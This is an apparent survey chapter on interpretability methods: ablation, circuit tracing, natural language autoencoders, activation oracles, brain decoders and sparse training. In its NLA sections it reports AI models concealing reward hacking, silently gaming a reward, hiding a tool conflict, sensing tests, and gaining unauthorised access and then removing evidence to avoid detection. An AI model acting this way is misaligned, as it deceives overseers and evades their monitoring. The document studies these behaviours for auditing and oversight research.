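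Recordings from HVC explained the difference. HVC's activity dropped sharply when it stopped receiving excitation from Nif. Over the next few days the activity returned to its old pattern without the birds having to relearn the song, probably because neurons in HVC adjusted their own sensitivity. Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if a behaviour depends on its activity but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it supplies information or computation unavailable elsewhere. Nif seems to be permissive for an adult's song.

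They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted the skill, but one of the affected rats could still perform it ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

Setting a head's output to zero is somewhat like silencing Nif, because later layers may depend on a normal level of input even if they don't need the information in it. But a network with fixed weights can't recover over the next two days, as the brain did. Replacing the output with an average keeps the input closer to normal, so researchers can better separate the effect of losing the information from the effect of an abnormal input level.

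### When removing a part does little damage

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. Three heads in GPT-2 small are mainly responsible for copying "Mary" into the prediction. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported that removing the three heads reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

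*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pair of tests on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its premotor cortex show activity that predicts what it will do. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, this activity quickly returned to what it would have been without the interruption, but it didn't recover when they silenced both. They also cut the fibres that connect the two sides and found that each could hold the plan alone. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, but normally one can correct the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether the mouse needs its premotor cortex to hold the plan at all.

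Eye movements show the same pattern. *Methods matter*, a guide to such experiments, reports that an animal soon recovers its rapid eye movements after permanently losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not after losing both. A brief disturbance can also show whether one area depends on another. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* explains that if several areas hold a choice independently, the others will soon correct the disturbed one, but if one area controls the choice, disturbing it will leave the others biased too. In its experiment, disturbing the superior colliculus could have this lasting effect on the cortex.

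In networks, researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a head's direct effect with how much the correct word's logit falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is what the head adds to that logit without going through later components. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied a lot from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the prediction improved.

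Part of the compensation is arithmetic. Before a network calculates the logits, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it scales up everything else by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could explain about 30% of self-repair.

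*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components already partly cancel the main component's effect in the intact network, rather than switching on only after researchers remove it. Suppose a main component adds 4 to the gap, a *counterweight* subtracts half of whatever the main component adds, and everything else adds 1. The gap is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Without the main component, the counterweight subtracts nothing and the gap is 1. The gap has fallen by only 2 without any backup switching on, although the main component was contributing 4.

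To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main signal gradually. A backup that switches on only after a failure should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight's effect should change steadily from the start. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream components responded roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much of what looks like self-repair in these tasks is already there before the ablation. But the detailed results come from a single true-or-false task, and three of the ten heads in the two-name task did not show the linear pattern.

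On either account, removing heads one at a time understates their importance. Jonas and Kording's transistor experiment had the same problem with possible backups. Gong and colleagues avoided it without testing every combination of heads by first removing the three main copying heads, then measuring how much more each remaining head mattered than before. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that studied only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

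### From mattering to having a role

Wang and colleagues proposed that the three heads that matter copy whichever name they attend to, and called them *name movers*. If so, a head should raise a name's logit more when it attends to that name more, and the correlation between the two was above 0.81. They also used the heads' weights to calculate what each would output if it attended to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

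Two other heads instead lowered the logit of the name they attended to, and disrupting them made the gap larger. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong, though someone with only the ablation scores might call them faulty.

The direction of an interchange intervention also affects which roles researchers can see. They can start with the normal sentence and disrupt one head, or start with a sentence that lacks the needed information and restore one head. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", disrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one has the full effect. If both heads are necessary, disrupting one has the full effect and restoring one has none.

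Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that this happens in the two-name task. Disrupting heads made backup heads look unimportant, while restoring heads made those that detect repeated names look unimportant, because they work only with the help of others. When the two sentences differed only in the order of the names, the two methods ranked the heads similarly in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names in the second sentence, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Doing the swap both ways is useful because a difference between the two results indicates that the head's effect depends on the rest of the network.

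### Circuit tracing: how the roles fit together

Wang and colleagues traced how the heads connect by working backwards from the output with *path patching*. An ordinary interchange intervention replaces a head's output everywhere it goes, but path patching replaces it only on the way to a chosen destination. With it, they found four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to John. Those four get their information from heads that detect that John has appeared before. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including the backups.

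When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit retained 87% of the original gap. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network, which should leave the two with similar gaps if the circuit is complete. For one set of heads found by searching, the gaps differed by 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56. The circuit can do most of the task, but it evidently leaves out parts that the whole network can use.

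The effects of separate parts don't simply add up, either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced the gap less than replacing those of only the 26 heads in the circuit.

An account of how the roles fit together should also predict new mistakes. If the network finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something, and the network rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

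Researchers can also trace circuits made of learned features, which is roughly how Anthropic found that Claude's description of its own addition was inaccurate. The usual steps are as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, or a similar network, to rewrite the model's activations as features.
2. Run the sentence through the model and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. If an earlier feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a later one has a strength of 0.3, it contributes 0.6.
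4. Leave out the small contributions, and name the remaining features by looking at what activates them.
5. Suppress or amplify some of these features in the original model, and check whether the later features and the output change as the diagram predicts.

The first four steps produce a hypothesis about one prompt, and the fifth tests it. The calculation in the third step often takes the heads' attention as given. That would be a serious omission in the two-name sentence, because the network chooses between Mary and John largely by directing the name movers' attention. A diagram might show that the network moves "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, but not why it moves "Mary" rather than "John".

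Activations can be divided into features in more than one way. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features, although each set as a whole covers much the same part of the activations. Two diagrams of the same model could therefore have different parts.

### When an intervention points to the wrong place

An intervention can change the output as predicted and still lead researchers to the wrong part of the network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when researchers intervene on a combination of activations.

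Suppose an activation a is −1 when the answer is John and 1 when it is Mary, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, b, can change the answer, but it is 0 in both cases. A researcher suspects that the average of a and b carries the answer. She copies that average from a sentence whose answer is Mary into one whose answer is John, without changing the difference between a and b. The average goes from −0.5 to 0.5, so a becomes 0 and b becomes 1. The answer changes to Mary, which seems to confirm her suspicion.

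In fact, she has set b to a value it never takes in ordinary sentences. Makelov and colleagues call the route through b a dormant parallel pathway. She could discover the mistake by copying a and b separately. Neither copy would change the output, since b is 0 in both sentences and no later layer uses a. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers have contested this account of interventions on combinations of activations, but the arithmetic at least shows that a successful swap doesn't by itself identify the information the network normally uses.

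Another check is to compare the chosen component with others of the same type in the same layer, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does, because almost any important component will affect the output somehow. On one measure, a group of components that carried a cue to the answer had 2.85 times the effect of random ones. But when the researchers scored the effect over the whole output sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* replaced a block's output with a disturbance of the same size, unrelated to what the block had computed. If that does as much damage as removing the block, the damage may have little to do with the block's function.

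The quality of the edit matters too. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case where editing the supposed location of a behaviour seemed to provide strong evidence that the behaviour was located there. The evidence disappeared when the researchers replaced improvised edits with the best possible ones. They conclude that successful edits alone cannot show where a behaviour is located.

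The finch experiments show that even a sensible control may not be enough. Otchy and colleagues injected the same drug just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song didn't change. This ruled out leakage into HVC as the cause of the original effect. The effect did depend on where the drug was injected, yet Nif wasn't supplying anything essential to the adult bird's song.

Sometimes no small part of a network may be responsible for a behavior. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studied a model that operates web pages and sometimes refers to buttons or other elements that don't exist. The researchers amplified some components tenfold and added noise to others, one at a time, but no single component had much influence on these errors. Changing groups of components corrected some errors and caused others.

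### What neuroscience's methods add

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort the methods of neuroscience by Marr's three levels. Ablation and measurements of what activates a neuron mostly concern the physical parts. Probes and studies of how groups of neurons represent information help identify the algorithm. Careful studies of behaviour help establish what problem the system is solving. They observe that interpretability researchers have concentrated on the physical parts and have done comparatively little work on what problem the system is solving.

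For example, researchers who want to understand deception in a model might start by looking for heads or neurons that are active when it lies. He, Achterberg and colleagues would also have them define what counts as lying for an AI system and find out which inputs and internal states lead to it. At the algorithmic level, the researchers would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. If they didn't first establish what lying is and what leads to it, they might find a component that responds to false statements in general and mistake it for one involved in deception.

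Psychophysics, in which experimenters vary a stimulus in small steps and measure how people respond, would suit the two-name task. A researcher could add one mention of Mary at a time, move the names further apart, and record when the model begins to make mistakes. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found the sentences that confused the model without knowing the circuit. Before anyone examined a head, these mistakes would have suggested that the model rules out repeated names, which would have given the researchers a better idea of what to look for.

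The experiments on brains add comparisons that separate explanations a single intervention can't. Silencing an area on one side of the brain and then on both distinguishes redundancy from irrelevance, and comparing sudden with permanent loss can distinguish a permissive area from an instructive one. Recovery also needs careful interpretation. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds whose song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds eventually sang almost as before, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal.

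The algorithm may therefore be the most stable part of a mechanism. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models of different sizes, or at different stages of training, used similar algorithms although the heads involved had changed. They recommend testing an explanation under new conditions to see which parts still hold. For the two-name task, the claim that heads of a certain type rule out the repeated name might hold in another model even if the list of 26 heads from GPT-2 small does not.

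## Training a second model to put internal activity into words

Researchers need a guess about what part of a network does before they can learn much from swapping or removing that part. A *learned translator*, a second model trained to turn the internal activity of a network or a brain into words, can supply that guess. The translator is itself a trained network, so researchers have to decide how much to trust its descriptions.

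### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Nobody has correct descriptions of activations, so a model can't be trained to describe them from labeled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that doesn't need such examples. Its *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, grades a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it.

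An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* takes the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and has to produce the original numbers. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run ordinary text through the model under study and record an activation, h, which is a long list of numbers.
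2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a guess at h, and measure the squared distance between the guess and h.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer's low-error descriptions more likely, and gradient descent to bring the reconstructor's guesses closer.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the average error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

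The objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the score went up. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. But the verbalizer also learned its style, and perhaps some of its assumptions, from another model's guesses. The researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

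### What NLAs turned up in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The NLA's text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to keep representing the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched.

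In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The text referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that Claude had planned to deceive anyone. They traced the circuit and found that the earlier answer influenced the final one more strongly than the tool's result did.

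The audit also looked for signs that Claude thought somebody was testing it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, where Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any one of them referred to an evaluation. The percentages therefore don't measure how strongly Claude suspected a test, and a larger sample would probably have raised them. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed. Comparisons between conditions are more informative than the percentages. Signs of awareness generally became rarer when the team made test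 prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed Claude's activations towards "this is a test".

#### The auditing benchmark

The most demanding trial was an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 features, such as chocolate in recipes, that supposedly earn AI answers higher scores from the models that grade them. They then trained it to use 47 of these features in its answers and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent acted as the auditor and won if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in its graders.

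Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of audits with an NLA still failed. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 72% to 80% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to identify the correct report.

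The NLA helped auditors connect odd habits to their cause, but it did not help them find significantly more of the habits. Its usefulness also depended on which layer it translated. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting graders. When auditors could search the documents about the Oxford study directly, they did well without the NLA, and it gave no added benefit.

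The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had learned from those documents. Its mention of the Oxford study might have come partly from that training, which makes the result weaker evidence that the information was in the activation, though an auditor who wants to find the problem may not care.

### Fluent and wrong

The text an NLA produces often contains invented details. When Claude was writing a couplet about a carrot, the NLA's text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. The invented details usually relate to the subject. For a passage about Korean royal records, for instance, the text may name a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

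Researchers look for themes and give more weight to a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true in tests. Those tests covered only claims about the prompt's text, which anyone can check by reading it. Errors in claims about Claude's reasoning are much harder to catch.

The amount of computation required is another limit. Reinforcement learning for one open model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The finished NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it translates, so the researchers consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

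In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the number of false claims the verbalizer makes. Working with the open model Qwen3-8B, they added another language model as a judge, which rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged text, which is hard to prove wrong. Using the judge for only the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate without this side effect.

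Longer training can also make an NLA less useful. In the first 100 rounds, its text became more informative on every test. After that, it became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved mathematics problems, although reconstruction kept improving. A verbalizer with limited space does best by writing whatever most improves the reconstruction, which may be a quotation from the prompt rather than what an auditor wants to know.

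Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a related weakness in the score. Suppose one description fits activations that are −1 or 1, equally often, and another fits activations that are 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, equally often. Both sets average 0, so the reconstructor's best guess is 0 for each. The average squared error is then 1 for each, so the score doesn't reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. The researchers instead modelled the whole range of activations compatible with a description and rewarded descriptions that made the real activation likely. In three families of models, this kept the benefits of the usual training while slowing the growth of invented claims.

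### Asking questions instead

Unlike an NLA, which describes activations without being given a question, an *activation oracle* answers a specific question about them, such as whether the user seems to be a doctor. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built theirs in *Activation Oracles* by training a language model to take both the question and another model's activations as input. This training requires examples with known answers. For example, if a hidden instruction tells a model to talk about quantum mechanics, the trainers know how the oracle should answer a question about that instruction. The researchers also trained the oracle on classification tasks and on predicting the surrounding text, and found that more varied training helped.

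The main example is a model trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word from the model's activations.

A question can mislead an oracle by suggesting an answer. If asked whether Claude thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could say "yes" because that seems plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian had no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that small changes in a question's wording shifted scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to get past an electronic lock, one of these oracles made up a story about memorable brand names.

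Another problem, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), is that an oracle may recover the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. If it recovers "how do I pick a lock?", it can judge that the request is suspicious whether or not the original model did. The paper proposes several improvements, including better training conversations and activations from several layers, but predicts that a better basic training task would help most.

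NLAs could have the same problem, and one of Bazzani and Mossing's results bears on it. They wanted to test NLAs on knowledge that a model has but can't report when asked. To check that they had found such knowledge, they asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with the NLA's text than with the original document. This also suggests that the NLA had not just copied out the document, although the verbalizer might have done some of the inferring itself.

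### Turning brain activity into language

A brain decoder is easier to grade than a model that puts a network's activity into words, even though brains are much harder to record than networks. Researchers know which sentence a person heard or tried to say, so they can count the words the decoder got wrong.

The most accurate decoders use electrodes inside the head. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man whose speech had become mostly unintelligible because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech, and he trained the decoder by trying to say known sentences. After half an hour of training data, it got 99.6% of words right from a vocabulary of 50. After another 1.4 hours, its accuracy was 90.2% with a vocabulary of 125,000, and this rose to about 97.5% with further data.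 He used it for months to hold conversations at roughly 32 words a minute. The decoder relies on his attempts to move his mouth and tongue, and a language model helps choose the most likely words.

Silent speech is harder to decode. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with similar implants to imagine saying sentences. At best, the decoder got about 74% of words right from the same large vocabulary. It also picked up some number words when people silently counted shapes, though nobody had told them to count in words. But when people thought freely in response to open-ended questions, the output was mostly nonsense. The researchers also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

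Decoders that don't require surgery are less accurate. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow, to record three people for 16 hours each as they listened to stories. A language model proposed wordings, a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause, and the decoder kept the wordings whose predictions best matched the recorded activity. The result often gave the gist of a new story but seldom the exact words. When a speaker said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive. A team at Meta (2025) decoded what 35 volunteers were typing, using magnetic sensors around the head for some and electrodes on the scalp for others. With the magnetic sensors, the decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best volunteer.

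Tang and colleagues also tested whether their decoder needed the subject's cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's brain recordings did badly, and subjects could disrupt the decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

With electrodes in the right place and a person who has helped train the decoder, a computer can write down nearly every word that person tries to say, and up to about three-quarters of the words they deliberately imagine saying. With a brain scanner, it can give the gist of a story they are listening to. None of these decoders can write down what an unwilling stranger is thinking or turn someone's wandering thoughts into reliable sentences. Developers can record a language model's activations without its cooperation, but they have no transcript of its thoughts to check the translation against.

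### Why trust a translator that was itself trained?

Trainers shape the verbalizer by scoring its output, as they did with the model under study. If good scores don't show how the model works, they don't show how the verbalizer works either. A third network trained to explain the second would have the same problem, and so on. To end this regress, researchers need a way to check the verbalizer's descriptions without assuming they are correct.

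#### Rebuilding the activation

NLAs have a built-in check, which is to reconstruct the activation from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this tests whether the text is enough to identify the activation, and that a false description can be enough. For example, a cloakroom attendant asked for "the dentist's coat" may bring the right coat even if its owner is a surgeon, as long as the attendant also thinks the owner is a dentist. The verbalizer and reconstructor can share such mistakes because they learn together.

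*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system that Chalnev developed independently. The system's descriptions could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. The paper therefore proposes a different test, in which a monitor reads the NLA's text and has to rank a true account of what happened above closely matched false ones.

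A score for the whole text also reveals little about any one sentence in it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be much use for judging a single claim.

#### Acting on the translation

Researchers can also test a translation by changing the activation. At the end of the first line of the carrot couplet, the NLA's text suggested that Claude was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the text so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activations at that point. About half the time, Claude then ended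 the poem with "mouse" or "house".

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the reconstructor is a language model that can turn text about mice into mouse-like activations. Adding the difference might therefore have pushed Claude towards mice even if the original description had been wrong. The researchers raise a version of this objection. A stricter test is to replace the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

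In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference to the activations at a single token, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. Because the edited text was about reward and the effect was on Claude's choice of number, the edit did not simply promote a word. This is the result one would expect if the translation had picked up something Claude was using. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the set-up through the public version of the model.

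#### Planting a secret

In a third kind of check, researchers put something into a model and test whether the translator can recover it. The Taboo word and the hidden motive in the auditing game are examples. The researchers know the answer in advance, so fluent but false text counts as a failure.

Planted secrets may be easier to find than problems that arise in normal training, because researchers often plant them by training a model hard on one narrow thing, which could leave unusually strong traces. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor had to identify which edits to a prompt would change an ordinary model's behaviour. Three kinds of tool that read activations, including NLAs, did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the predictor used them. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in auditing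 games with narrowly trained models. One likely reason they didn't help here is that the question was about causes. A judge found an explicit causal claim in the NLA's text for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the NLA did not change its results on this test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances. If so, even a perfect translation of the activations would not provide that information, and researchers would have to run the model under those circumstances to find out.

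#### Opening up a brain-to-speech decoder

Brain decoders need checking too, and researchers have tried to find out how one of them works. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studies a network that turns recordings from electrodes deep in the brain into speech audio. The recordings came from one participant, who said sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. The decoder did far better on spoken sentences than on imagined ones, and the researchers used interchange interventions to find out why.

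The researchers ran the decoder on an imagined sentence but replaced a whole layer's activations with those from the same sentence spoken aloud. The correlation between the decoder's output and the true sound rose to 0.954. The reverse swap lowered it to 0.177. They conclude that the gap between spoken and imagined speech comes mainly from how the decoder organises information, not from the quality of the brain signal. That doesn't follow, because each layer in this decoder gets its input only from the one before. Once a whole layer had been replaced, the output depended only on the spoken recording, which also had the better signal.

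Their smaller swaps are more informative. They kept 16 of the first layer's 64 channels from the matching spoken sentence and took the rest from a different one. The correlation was 0.666 when they kept the 16 channels they had identified as important and 0.564 when they kept a random block, so the important channels seem to carry more than their share of the useful information. In the other direction, though, the chosen and random channels both gave 0.575. No single neuron made much difference.

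These experiments located some of the information inside the decoder but didn't explain how the decoder turns brain activity into speech. They also depended on having the same sentences both spoken and imagined, so that the researchers already knew what the output should be. Studying the inside of a translator may therefore raise the same problems of interpretation that the translator was meant to solve.

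With the Russian replies, however, the NLA's text led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they could then read the data themselves. After that, it no longer mattered whether the translation had been faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs as an easy source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. This works less well when there is nothing to look up, as with a claim about what Claude suspected at a particular moment.

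### Using translators before they are reliable

Later audits at Anthropic have relied on NLAs for claims of that kind. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain access it should not have had and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. They also report that, during Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLAs exposed cases where the model seemed to be considering how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading.

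Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team explains why the team isn't waiting for better tools. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what models write, including their reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the update, translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

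## Training networks whose mechanisms can be read

Probes, swaps and translators all start from a network that somebody has already trained without regard to what happens inside it. Researchers can also step in earlier and change the training so that it produces a network people can read. The general form adds a second term to the loss:

loss = output error + λ × penalty on internal structure

The penalty is a number that grows as the network's internals depart from what the trainer wants, for example as the network uses more connections. The trainer chooses λ (lambda). If λ is zero, training is ordinary, and the higher λ is, the more output error the trainer accepts to bring the internals closer to what they want. In the two-weight network, adding λ × (w₁² + w₂²) favours the balanced weights over the lopsided ones, but the trained network outputs 1.8 instead of 2 at λ = 0.1, and 0 at λ =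 1.

Some methods set a hard limit instead of a penalty, and others leave the loss unchanged and control which weights each example can update.

### Transformers with almost no connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so it is hard to trace one computation separately from the rest. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They reduced the number kept over roughly the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

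The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a second round of training to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a *dense* model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted Python code equally well.

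The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value forward, which determines the closing mark. This explanation is as complete as the one for the symmetry detector, and it comes from a network that learned to write code.

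Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long nested lists. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

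Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret because the circuits looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. The components of the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

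Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, estimated how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could describe one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied brought back at least three-quarters of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else brought back at most a quarter. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore helps considerably, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short description. The rules also describe only when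 a weight matters, not what it contributes.

Trainers can limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active for any token. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction, and the median was 12.

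### What readability costs

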